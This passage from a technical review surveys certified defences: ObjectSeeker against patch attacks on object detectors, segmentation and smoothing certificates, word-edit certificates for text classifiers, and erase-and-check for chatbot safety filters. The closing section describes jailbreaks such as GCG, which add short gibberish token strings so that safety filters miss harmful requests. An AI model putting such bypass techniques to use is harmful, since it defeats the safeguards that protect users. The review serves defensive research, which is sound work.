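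ObjectSeeker accepts an object if the detector finds it in at least one of these copies. A majority vote over the copies could never certify anything, even with a perfect rule for matching boxes. The two copies from each line show opposite sides of the image, so the patch is visible in at least one of them, and therefore in at least 60 of the 120.

This produces many duplicate boxes, because the detector may find the same motorbike in dozens of masked copies, sometimes with only half of it visible. ObjectSeeker removes them in two steps. It first runs the detector on the unmasked image and deletes any box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that encloses them all. The final list contains these merged boxes and all the boxes from the unmasked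 image.

### The check over every patch position

As with ablation, the detector gives the same result on a copy that masks the whole patch, whatever the attacker paints there. The attacker can still add boxes through the other copies and control every box from the unmasked image, so the proof must show that these boxes cannot remove the object from the final list.

Suppose more than 40% of a box from a clean copy lies on the real object. A box from the unmasked image can delete that box only by covering more than 60% of its area. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the deleting box must also overlap the object. Merging only enlarges boxes, so some box with the right label always overlaps the object, whether or not the original box is deleted.

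The same reasoning gives a minimum for how much of the object the surviving box covers:

(0.6 · *M* − *O*) / *G*.

Here *M* is the area of the box from the clean copy, *O* is the area of that box outside the object's true box, and *G* is the area of the true box. If a pedestrian's true box has 20,000 pixels and the detector returns a box of 12,000 pixels, 2,000 of them outside the true box, the formula gives 0.26, which means at least 26% of the pedestrian's true box stays covered.

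To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check every position the patch could take. They certify the object only if, for each position, some copy masks the whole patch and still yields a box for which the formula exceeds a chosen minimum (zero in the main tests). The certificate is deterministic.

The check uses the object's true box, which is known only for labelled test images. A car on the road can therefore run ObjectSeeker but gets no certificate for the scene in front of it. RS-Del, however, can calculate a radius for any new file without knowing the correct label.

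### The cost of trusting one detection

On ordinary images, a mistake in any of the 120 copies can put a false box in the final list. For example, a detector can mistake half a motorbike for a bicycle. Xiang and colleagues limit such mistakes by requiring boxes from masked copies to have high confidence, at least 0.8 for one of their detectors. Precision was very low without the deletion and merging steps, but AP fell by only about one percentage point when they were used.

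ObjectSeeker also needs a lot of computation, since it runs the detector 121 times per image. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, smaller images and eight graphics cards, it processed an image in 40 milliseconds, and certified recall hardly changed. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time of an ordinary detector on one card, and it certifies more than ObjectSeeker when computation is limited to less than about 20 times that of the ordinary detector.

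### Certified recall at three distances

Xiang and colleagues used three datasets: VOC (everyday photographs, 20 object classes), COCO (everyday photographs, 80 object classes) and KITTI (driving scenes). The table gives results for YOLOR, a fast general-purpose detector, against one square patch that covers 1% of the image. A patch is "over" the object if it overlaps the object's box at all, and "far" if the gap between them exceeds 10% of the image's height and width. Without a defence, YOLOR's AP was 94.3% on VOC, 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI.

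| Dataset | Defence | AP on clean images | Certified recall, far patch | Certified recall, near patch | Certified recall, patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
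| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker does better in every row even though, unlike DetectorGuard, it also guarantees the label. DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 5.2% of the clean VOC images. With a detector based on a Swin Transformer, ObjectSeeker's certified recall against far patches rose to 68.0% on VOC but fell to 34.9% on COCO.

If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the last column applies, because Xiang and colleagues found that patches over the object are always the hardest case. About nine in ten objects in the driving scenes then have no guarantee. Small objects explain part of this. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, which may cover them completely and make them impossible for any defence to recover.

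The figures for far patches overstate the protection, because the certificate accepts any overlap with the object, however small. On KITTI, Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of objects by the usual IoU standard, yet they certified 82.3%, so certified recall is not a lower limit on ordinary recall. When they averaged the VOC results over a range of stricter requirements for how much of the object the box must cover, certified recall fell to 34.5% for far patches and about 4% for patches over the object.

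### What an attacker can still do

A patch can still cause false detections. It remains visible in the unmasked image and in at least half of the masked copies, and a false box from any of them can reach the final list. Accepting a single detection makes an object harder to hide but gives the attacker more chances to create a false one, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. The attacker can also add a box with the wrong label on top of the correct one.

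The certificate guarantees little about the object's location. If the patch makes the detector return one "pedestrian" box around the whole image, ObjectSeeker deletes the more accurate pedestrian boxes from the masked copies, and the guarantee still holds. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a defence could replace every alert with image-sized boxes of all classes and keep the same certified recall. Such boxes would count as errors on clean images, so AP has to be reported alongside certified recall.

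They also tested a version that certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. Its certified recall with YOLOR was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. They consider this stronger guarantee much harder to achieve for patches near or over the object.

A certificate for a 1% patch does not cover a larger one, but ObjectSeeker's masks do not depend on the patch size, so researchers can repeat the check for any size without changing the defence. As the patch grew to 10% of the image, certified recall on VOC fell steadily for patches over the object but barely changed for near and far patches.

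Two patches on opposite sides of an object can defeat the masks, because a masked copy of the image that hides one patch may still show the other. Xiang and colleagues tried combining masks in pairs against two patches of 0.5% each. On 200 VOC images, 51.7% of objects passed the check for patches far from the object, and 5.1% passed for patches over it. They tested only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates, not certificates.

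### Patches in the physical world

Printed patches have hidden objects from real cameras. Xiang and Mittal cite T-shirts with printed patterns that made detectors miss the wearer, and a printed patch that hid objects some distance away from it. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe earlier attacks that altered the entire surface of a stop sign, and say they knew of no such attack outside research.

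ObjectSeeker best covers patches that are far from the object. A T-shirt print lies over the object, where certified recall is lowest, and can easily exceed the assumed patch size of 1% of the image. A print that takes up a quarter of the wearer's bounding box stays within that limit only while the box fills less than 4% of the image. The guarantee therefore lapses as the person comes closer, when missing them is most dangerous, unless the researchers have also certified larger patches. No masking defence can handle a fully repainted stop sign, because masking the attack also hides the sign.

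In another respect, the certificates are stricter than necessary. They cover attackers who can set every pixel of the patch to any value, but ink, lighting and viewing angle limit what a printed patch can show. Some objects without a certificate may therefore be safe in practice.

Newer detectors remain vulnerable to patches. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches designed for image classifiers on object detectors. The patches alone lowered the AP of YOLOv8 from 36.7% to 33.4%, and patches with added image noise lowered it to 15.9%. The comparison does not include noise alone, so the noise may account for much of the larger drop. Noise also alters the whole image, so a patch certificate would not cover the combination.

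### Segmentation, where every pixel has a vote

A segmentation model labels each pixel of an image, for example as road, sky or person. Like a detector, it has many outputs, but each pixel is in the same place in every copy, so its label can be decided by a separate vote across the copies. The model must also label pixels that are hidden from it, which is difficult.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, solve this with Demasked Smoothing. They divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and make five masked copies, with each column visible in exactly one of them. One network fills in the masked parts of each copy with plausible content, and an ordinary segmentation model labels the completed copies. Each pixel gets the label with the most votes.

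A patch can touch two neighbouring columns, so it can affect two of the five copies. If all five agree on a pixel, at least three votes stay the same under any attack, so the label is certified. This is the 2Δ condition again, with a lead of five votes and Δ = 2. The network that fills in the copies needs no separate proof, because its only input is what the mask leaves visible.

Filling in the masked parts of the image is essential. In a test on 200 images, Yatsura and colleagues showed the model one band of the image at a time, as Levine and Feizi do for classification. The mean IoU between predicted and true regions was 0.4% when the rest of the image was left masked and 9.1% when it was filled in. Demasked Smoothing reached 19.1%.

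Yatsura and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee that reduces accuracy less. It keeps the model's ordinary output and uses the masked copies only to check it. The masks are arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If a pixel's label on the full image matches its label on every filled-in copy, it also matches the label on the copy without the patch, so the attack cannot have changed it. Otherwise the system raises an alert for that pixel. Papers on patches call this "certified detection", meaning detection of the attack, not of objects. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends it in image classification to inputs that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies receive different labels.

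The table shows results on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes, for a model with an undefended mean IoU of 53.1%.

| Guarantee | Patch size | Mean IoU on clean images | Pixels correct and certified | Certified recall, average over classes | False alerts on correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same | 0.5% of the image | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | None |
| The label stays the same or an alert follows | 1% of the image | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 20.0% |

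The version that keeps the label loses more than half of the mean IoU, while the version that raises alerts flags a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels even when there is no attack. The share of certified pixels also makes both versions look better than they are, because large regions such as sky and road dominate it. Certified recall, here the certified share of each class's pixels, is much lower when every class counts equally. A pedestrian who takes up few pixels is therefore far less likely to be certified than the road.

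### Small changes to the whole image

A different kind of certificate covers small changes to every pixel instead of an arbitrary patch. Chiang et al. add Gaussian noise to 2,000 copies of an image and run a detector on each. They sort the boxes in each resulting list by position and class so that the same object tends to occupy the same place in every list. They then take the median of each coordinate across the lists, because one stray box can distort an average much more than a median.

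The proof bounds how far an attack can shift that median. In the tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the attacker could move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.36. With these settings, the median after an attack lies between about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the values from the original image. If the values in that range place a car's left edge between columns 100 and 110, no permitted attack can move the reported edge outside those columns. Combining the ranges for all four edges gives the worst possible IoU.

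This limits a box's position, which ObjectSeeker's main certificate does not, but the results were weak. On COCO, AP fell from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified AP was 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, so the bound may be very loose, although the attack ran for only 20 steps. The threat model also excludes patches, because changing a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) exceeds the limit of 0.36. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes the equivalent for segmentation, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and either certifies each pixel's label or abstains.

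Other researchers try to prove limits on the detector directly, without smoothing. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) calculate the worst IoU that a permitted change can cause, and test the method on handwritten digits and on runways seen from landing aircraft. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar that examines crops of 128 by 128 pixels. It concludes that such proofs do not yet extend to large detectors and datasets.

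*LipSSD* limits how quickly the outputs of most of the detector's layers can change with the input. On KITTI, this raised AP from 32.7% to 75.9% under a hiding attack that makes small changes to the whole image, while clean AP fell from 79.8% to 76.8%. On VOC, with a stronger attack, AP rose from 2.2% to 37.4%, but clean AP fell from 78.7% to 56.6%. These results were measured against known attacks, but the paper suggests that the same limits could one day support a certificate, as they already do for classification and segmentation.

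## Masking and deleting words in text classification

Texts are sequences, like program files, but far shorter. The emails, reviews and articles in this section average between 38 and 385 words, so a reduced copy holds at most a few dozen words and certificates cover fewer than ten edits. Small edits are enough for an attacker. In one example, replacing "intact" with "untouched" in "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" changed a classifier's label from positive to negative.

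### RanMASK and word substitutions

That example comes from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, who brought ablation to text with a method called RanMASK. It replaces a fixed percentage of the words in each copy with a mask symbol. The base classifier is usually RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words in English text, so it can already process the symbol and partly predict the missing words.

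The certificate covers any replacement of up to *r* words, including misspellings, since "fo0tba1l" is another word in the same position. It does not cover insertions or deletions. A stray space that turns "football" into "foot ball" is also not covered, because it changes the number of words.

RanMASK's condition for a certificate differs from Levine and Feizi's. Where they require *p* − Δ to exceed one half, Zeng and colleagues require

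*p* − βΔ > 0.5.

Here β is the winning label's share of the vote among copies that show at least one altered word. The idea is sound because an attack can only take away votes the label had in those copies. But β depends on which words are altered, and an attacker would choose the words with the highest β. Zeng and colleagues instead estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen words, found the average was almost equal to *p*, and used *p* in its place.

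In this example, a ten-word review has three words visible in each copy. The base classifier votes "positive" whenever "love" is visible and in 65% of the other copies. "Love" is visible in 30% of copies, so the positive share is 0.755. With β set to 0.755 and Δ = 0.3, the left side of the condition is 0.53, and RanMASK certifies the review against one substitution. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the base classifier vote "negative", only 45.5% of the votes stay positive and the prediction changes. With β set to 1, the left side is 0.455, and RanMASK correctly does not certify the review.

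The shortcut makes no difference when the vote is unanimous, and little difference when it is nearly unanimous. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 5 words on AG News, a set of short news items in four topics, with 90% of the words masked. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK at the same masking rate for *CERT-ED*, they got a median of 4 words. The shortcut or differences in training could explain the gap.

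Sentiment is harder to certify than topic. On SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the best median radius was 2 words, and reaching it lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. With 90% of the words masked, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, such as "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain that word.

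### CERT-ED and all three kinds of edit

*CERT-ED* applies RS-Del's random deletion to words. If the winning label leads the runner-up by a share *m* of the vote, the certified radius is

log(1 − *m*/2) / log p_del, rounded down.

A lead of 0.8 at a deletion rate of 90% certifies a text against four edits, in any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the attack program Clare fooled an undefended spam filter by making two edits to an email. CERT-ED certified the same email against three edits, so no two-edit attack on that email could fool it.

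An earlier framework, Text-CRS, also certifies against inserted and deleted words, but it treats an insertion as a change to the words' numerical representations combined with a reordering. Inserting one word at the start of an *n*-word text displaces words by a total of 2(*n* − 1) positions, while even a unanimous vote certifies a total displacement of at most *n*. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate that, for texts of more than two words, Text-CRS cannot guarantee protection against even one insertion at an arbitrary place.

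The table compares masking and deletion at a rate of 90%, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. IMDB contains film reviews, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable news alongside unreliable or satirical news. RanMASK's radius counts only substitutions, while CERT-ED's counts edits of any kind.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED median radius |
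|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 4 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 4 | 5 |

On four of the five datasets, CERT-ED covers more kinds of attack without losing accuracy or radius. On SpamAssassin and LUN, its median radius of 6 words is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows. Raising the rate to 95% increases both medians to 10 words, with accuracies of 97.8% and 96.1%, respectively. At 99%, the SpamAssassin median reaches 25 words, but accuracy drops to 84.2%.

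Such rates are too high for AG News. At 99%, about two-thirds of the copies of a 38-word item contain no words, and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

### Why masking can win on short texts

Masking keeps each surviving word in its place and preserves the length of the text. If a copy of a headline shows only "bank" in second position and "rates" in ninth, the base classifier can use the fact that six words separated them. Deletion leaves "bank rates", which reads like a phrase that was never in the headline. Huang and colleagues suggest that losing this positional information matters in short texts, where a copy may hold only four words.

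Their results by length support the explanation better than the AG News average does, because within two of the other datasets masking is more accurate on short texts and deletion on long ones. In the shortest quarter of LUN articles, with about 85 words each, masking was 98.2% accurate and deletion 97.2%. In the longest quarter, with about 404 words each, masking was 97.8% accurate and deletion 99.3%. For IMDB reviews, masking was 0.6 points more accurate than deletion in the shortest quarter and more than five points less accurate in the longest.

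A masked copy of a 400-word article contains about 360 mask symbols, and Huang and colleagues think this many masks confuse the base classifier. With 95% of the words masked, training on IMDB failed and accuracy was 50%, while deletion at the same rate reached 85.6%. RoBERTa's input limit may also contribute. The model reads at most 512 word pieces at a time, so a masked copy of a very long review does not fit, but a copy with most words deleted does.

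Deletion is faster than masking for the same reason as on programs. Certifying one IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking.

### Counting the texts inside a certificate

A radius of 4 substitutions is hard to compare with a radius of 3 edits because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues therefore also count the texts that each certificate covers. They report the base-10 logarithm of each count, called the log-cardinality, because the counts are enormous.

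For substitutions, the count is exact. With a vocabulary of *V* possible words, a text of *n* words has

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1)(*V* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *r*)(*V* − 1)^*r*

versions within *r* substitutions, including the original. Huang and colleagues set *V* to 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. A 200-word text then has about 10 million versions within one substitution, a log-cardinality of 7, and about 10^39 within six. For edits of all kinds they use a lower bound, which usually falls short of the true count by a factor of about ten.

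By this measure, CERT-ED's certificates for SatNews cover up to 10^10 times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. Each additional edit multiplies the count by roughly a million to ten million, so a factor of 10^10 amounts to less than two additional edits.

The count is also a very poor measure of how many texts matter, meaning those that keep the original message. Nearly all of the 10^39 texts contain random words that no attacker would use, such as an email in which "invoice" has become "giraffe". A reader would accept only a tiny share of them as the same message.

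### When one edit reverses the meaning

A certificate can cover texts whose correct label differs from the certified one. For example, "The critic likes this film" and "The critic hates this film" are one substitution apart. If a classifier labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of 1, it must also label the second positive, which is wrong. A perfect sentiment classifier would have a radius of 0 on both sentences. A larger radius on such inputs is evidence that the classifier mislabels the input or a text near it.

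If two texts with different correct labels are *d* edits apart, a classifier that gets both right cannot have a certified radius of *d* or more on either. How much this matters depends on the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can determine the sentiment of a text, while the signs of fake news tend to be spread through an article. Changing six words of a 228-word spam email rarely makes it legitimate, so the large radii on SpamAssassin are less likely to force wrong answers than equal radii on film reviews would be.

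Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that people would, in principle, judge to have the same meaning as the original. They cannot check this when certifying a classifier, so their certificate covers every substitution, whether or not it preserves the meaning.

One approach is to limit the attacker to synonyms. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) gives each word a set of permitted replacements, its nearest neighbours in a numerical space where words with similar uses lie close together. The attacker may replace any number of words, but only with words from their sets. If the sets are good, "likes" could become "enjoys" but never "hates".

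Such a certificate can cover a text in which every word has changed. If each word in a 200-word text has eight synonyms, the certificate covers 9^200 versions, or about 10^191, compared with 10^39 for six arbitrary substitutions. Bouri and colleagues bound how fast the classifier's outputs can change as the words' numerical representations change, and how fast that rate can change. On a Yahoo dataset, they certified correct predictions for 90.7% of texts. Their method applies to two older kinds of neural network, but not to models like RoBERTa.

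Certificates based on synonym sets assume that the attacker only replaces words with synonyms from the defender's list. Zeng and colleagues object that nobody can enforce this. Published attacks draw on lists with up to 50 synonyms per word, use a language model to find replacements that suit the context, or misspell words. Bouri and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The sets can also include words that aren't synonyms. For example, "good" and "bad" can be grouped together because they occur in similar sentences.

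Tests of SAFER, a 2020 method whose certificates cover synonym substitutions, show how much the word lists matter. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) attacked it on IMDB with three programs that find synonyms in different ways. SAFER's accuracy with RoBERTa fell from 93.2% to between 31.8% and 45.4%, while the undefended model's accuracy fell as low as 0.5%.

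Moon and colleagues' own defence adds noise inside the neural network and masks the words that most influence the result. It needs no synonym list, but its guarantee is given as a distance between numerical representations, not as a number of word edits. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and refills the gaps with similar ones, so its protection again depends on what the defender counts as similar. A guarantee based on edit distance avoids that dependence, but it also covers texts whose meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a stand-in for meaning-preserving attacks, which they consider the ones that matter.

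### AdaptDel: deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 1,000-word review keeps about 100 words per copy, far more than the base classifier needs, while a 50-word review keeps 5. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, sets the rate according to the length *n* of the text:

ψ(*n*) = max(p_lb, *p*(1 − *k*/*n*)).

Here p_lb is the lowest rate allowed, *p* is the rate that very long texts approach, and *k* controls how quickly they approach it. In the experiments, *p* is 1 and *k* is (1 − p_lb) times the average length, rounded down. Every text longer than average then keeps about *k* words per copy. Shorter texts use the rate p_lb, because a lower rate could reduce their certified radius to zero.

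If p_lb is 0.9 and the average length is 200 words, *k* is 20. A 1,000-word text then gets a rate of 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98. For a 150-word text, 1 − 20/150 is only about 0.87, so the rate stays at 0.9. Under the formula for a fixed rate, going from 0.9 to 0.98 would raise the maximum number of edits that a unanimous vote could certify for the 1,000-word text from 6 to 34.

That ceiling is only a guide, because the formula assumes that the attack doesn't change the deletion rate. An attacker who inserts 10 words makes the text 1,010 words long and raises its deletion rate from 0.98 to about 0.9802. If the rate stayed at 0.98, every copy made up only of original words would become 0.98^10, or about 0.82, times as likely as before. When the rate changes, the factor depends on how many words the copy keeps. A 10-word copy becomes 0.91 times as likely, and a 30-word copy 0.74 times. The attack therefore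 hurts the winning label more if its votes come mainly from long copies.

### The knapsack bound

The proof must again cover the worst possible base classifier, which is now the one that spreads the winning votes over copies of different lengths in the least favourable way. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items that each have a weight and a value. Here an item is one possible choice of words to keep from the longest common subsequence of the original and altered texts. Its weight is the probability of that choice under the original text, and its value is the probability of the matching choice under the altered text. The worst classifier assigns the winning label to items whose total weight matches the observed vote and whose total value is as small as possible.

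Let the original text have *n* words and a deletion rate of ψ, and let the altered text have *n*′ words and a rate of ψ′. Let *N* be the length of their longest common subsequence and μ the winning label's original share. A choice that keeps *i* words has

weight *w*ᵢ = (1 − ψ)^*i* · ψ^(*n* − *i*) and value *v*ᵢ = (1 − ψ′)^*i* · ψ′^(*n*′ − *i*).

If *h*ᵢ is the number of such choices that vote for the winning label, the problem is to

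minimise Σ *h*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, subject to Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ μ − 1 + ψ^(*n* − *N*) and 0 ≤ *h*ᵢ ≤ C(*N*, *i*).

The right side of the first condition is the smallest share of winning votes that must come from shared words, as in the proof for a fixed rate. The minimum of the sum is a lower bound on the label's share after the attack.

Unlike most knapsack problems, this one is easy to solve exactly because the ratio of value to weight always rises or always falls as *i* increases. The worst case gives winning votes first to the choices with the most words if the attack lengthens the text, or to those with the fewest if it shortens the text. The calculation stops when the votes reach the required weight and rounds the last group in the safe direction. A matching calculation gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share.

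For the 1,000-word text with 10 inserted words and an original share of 90%, the new bound is about half a percentage point below the 73.5% given by a fixed rate of 0.98. The adjustment is small in this example, but a valid certificate has to include it. When an attack both removes original words and changes the length, the published formula gives a bound slightly below the exact minimum, so the bound is still valid.

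### Searching for the radius

The bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share, so AdaptDel's algorithm doesn't need to list the altered texts. To test a radius *r*, it checks every way to divide *r* edits into deletions, insertions and substitutions. There are (*r* + 1)(*r* + 2)/2 of these combinations, which is 66 for a radius of 10. For each one, the algorithm computes a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for the runner-up. It raises *r* by one until, for some combination, the runner-up's upper bound reaches the top class's lower bound. The certified radius is the last *r* before that happens.

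The printed pseudocode instead returns the first value that failed, which would overstate every nonzero radius by one. The reported results do not seem to contain this error. With p_lb at 50%, the average radius on IMDB was 0.34, but the pseudocode would return at least 1 for any text that passed at zero. The search takes under 5% of the running time, and classifying the copies takes most of the rest.

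AdaptDel+ replaces the formula for the deletion rate with values fitted to data. It groups the training texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The best number is the one that gives the largest radius at which the share of texts both correctly classified and certified stays above a target, 40% for Yelp and 75% for the other datasets. Each trial requires smoothing a sample of texts, so the method uses golden-section search, which needs few trials. Calibration took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics card.

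Because the right deletion rates are unknown during training, the base classifier learns from texts with between 70% and 99% of their words deleted. The rate can jump between adjacent length groups, and an attacker can move a text into the next group by adding a word. The certificate remains valid because the rate depends only on length and the search accounts for the change.

### How much adapting the rate gains

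The next table compares the adaptive methods with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate, which is also AdaptDel's lowest rate. On Yelp, the classifier predicts each review's rating from one to five stars, and even the unsmoothed model reached only 69.3% accuracy.

| Dataset | CERT-ED accuracy | AdaptDel accuracy | AdaptDel+ accuracy | CERT-ED mean radius | AdaptDel mean radius | AdaptDel+ mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
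| Yelp | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that their methods raise the mean radius by over 50% on average and the median number of certified texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude. These gains come from AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN, where it more than doubled the mean radius. Plain AdaptDel raised it by 14% to 32%. Huang and colleagues also report that clean accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, but AdaptDel+ lost 3.1 points on LUN.

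Thirty orders of magnitude correspond to about five more edits, and a fixed deletion rate can achieve much of that gain. On SpamAssassin, the median log-cardinality was 38.7 for CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate and 72.7 for AdaptDel+. But CERT-ED at a fixed 95% had already reached 67.0 in the earlier paper, with a clean accuracy of 97.8%, higher than AdaptDel+'s. On LUN, CERT-ED at 95% reached 61.4 with 96.1% accuracy, while AdaptDel+ reached 66.9 with 95.1%. The median gain over a well-chosen fixed rate is about one edit.

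The case for adapting the deletion rate is stronger for long texts. AdaptDel leaves the rate unchanged for texts shorter than average, so it can improve only the longer ones. Most of its gain on Yelp and IMDB was in the longest quarter of the reviews, and results in the other three quarters were mixed. This explains why plain AdaptDel raised the mean radius but barely moved the median, because on IMDB a few very long reviews pull up the average length and more than half of the reviews fall below it. On LUN, AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods in the shortest quarter, which Huang and colleagues attribute to unstable calibration.

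### Common text attacks

For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with five programs. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace important words with similar ones, DeepWordBug misspells words, and Clare and BAE-I can also insert words. The table gives accuracy after two of the attacks, with both defences at a rate of 90%.

| Dataset | TextFooler: undefended | TextFooler: RanMASK | TextFooler: CERT-ED | Clare: undefended | Clare: RanMASK | Clare: CERT-ED |
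|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| IMDB | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| SpamAssassin | 36.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| LUN | 64.6% | 90.5% | 93.9% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| SatNews | 50.7% | 80.7% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

CERT-ED beat RanMASK on every dataset against the three attack programs that only replace or misspell words. Its results were mixed against the two that insert words, even though its certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. The time limit is the likely reason. Huang and colleagues stopped each attack after 10 minutes and counted it as a failure, and RanMASK takes longer to answer each query, so attacks on it could make fewer queries. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED but only 4,253 to RanMASK. On SatNews, Clare ran out of time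 on every text against both defences, so its figures there reflect only how slow it was.

Voting can also mislead these attacks, which look for words whose replacement slightly lowers the classifier's score. When Zeng and colleagues kept RanMASK's masking the same but averaged the base classifier's scores on AG News instead of counting votes, accuracy after TextFooler dropped from 55.1% to 42.7%. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from giving the attacker coarser information, and an attacker who adapts to the defence might overcome this.

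AdaptDel's larger certificates brought no measurable benefit against the same five attack programs. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews with a two-hour limit, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 48.5% for AdaptDel, 53.0% for CERT-ED and 43.0% for RanMASK, but the sample is too small to reliably separate AdaptDel from CERT-ED. Accuracy fell to 10.0% for FreeLB, which trains a model on small changes to the words' numerical representations and offers no certificate. However, FreeLB was the most accurate of the four on IMDB against Clare (73.5%) and BAE-I (73.0%).

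## Prompts and search results: certificates against added text

Text certificates such as CERT-ED's cover a handful of edits. Attackers who target chatbots and search engines can often add dozens of words, because the result doesn't have to pass for the original text. A chatbot may have a safety filter, a classifier that blocks harmful requests before the language model answers them. The attacker adds text that makes the filter miss the request or makes the model comply with it, known as a jailbreak. In a search engine, the owner of a page adds text that raises the page's rank.

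Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that many of these additions look like gibberish and are easy for people to spot. They cite GCG, an automated attack that succeeded up to 84% of the time on chatbots such as GPT-3.5 by adding only 20 tokens (words or word pieces).

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence erases every possible addition of up to *d* tokens in turn. It runs the safety filter on the full prompt and on each remainder, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

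Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt, and an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to it. One of the erasures removes those tokens and leaves the original prompt, which the filter flags. Erase-and-check therefore flags the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added. So for any value of *d*, the certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered ones.

One of the two filters was Llama 2, a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or not. It flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset. The other was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, which flagged all 120 test prompts after training on the other 400. This result implies, with 95% confidence, an accuracy of at least 97.5% on similar prompts, but other kinds of harmful request could be harder to detect.

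The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. The last column of the table uses 16 original tokens, about the average length of the harmful prompts, with 20 added tokens and *d* = 20.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Remainders to check in a prompt of *n* tokens | Example with 36 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | Up to *nd* | 530 |
| Scattered anywhere | C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*) | About 55 billion |

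For scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt with *d* = 2 and 28 seconds with *d* = 6. Kumar and colleagues measured these times on harmless prompts that averaged 14 tokens, for which *d* = 6 requires checking about 6,500 remainders. A 100-token prompt would require checking about 1.3 billion at the same *d*.

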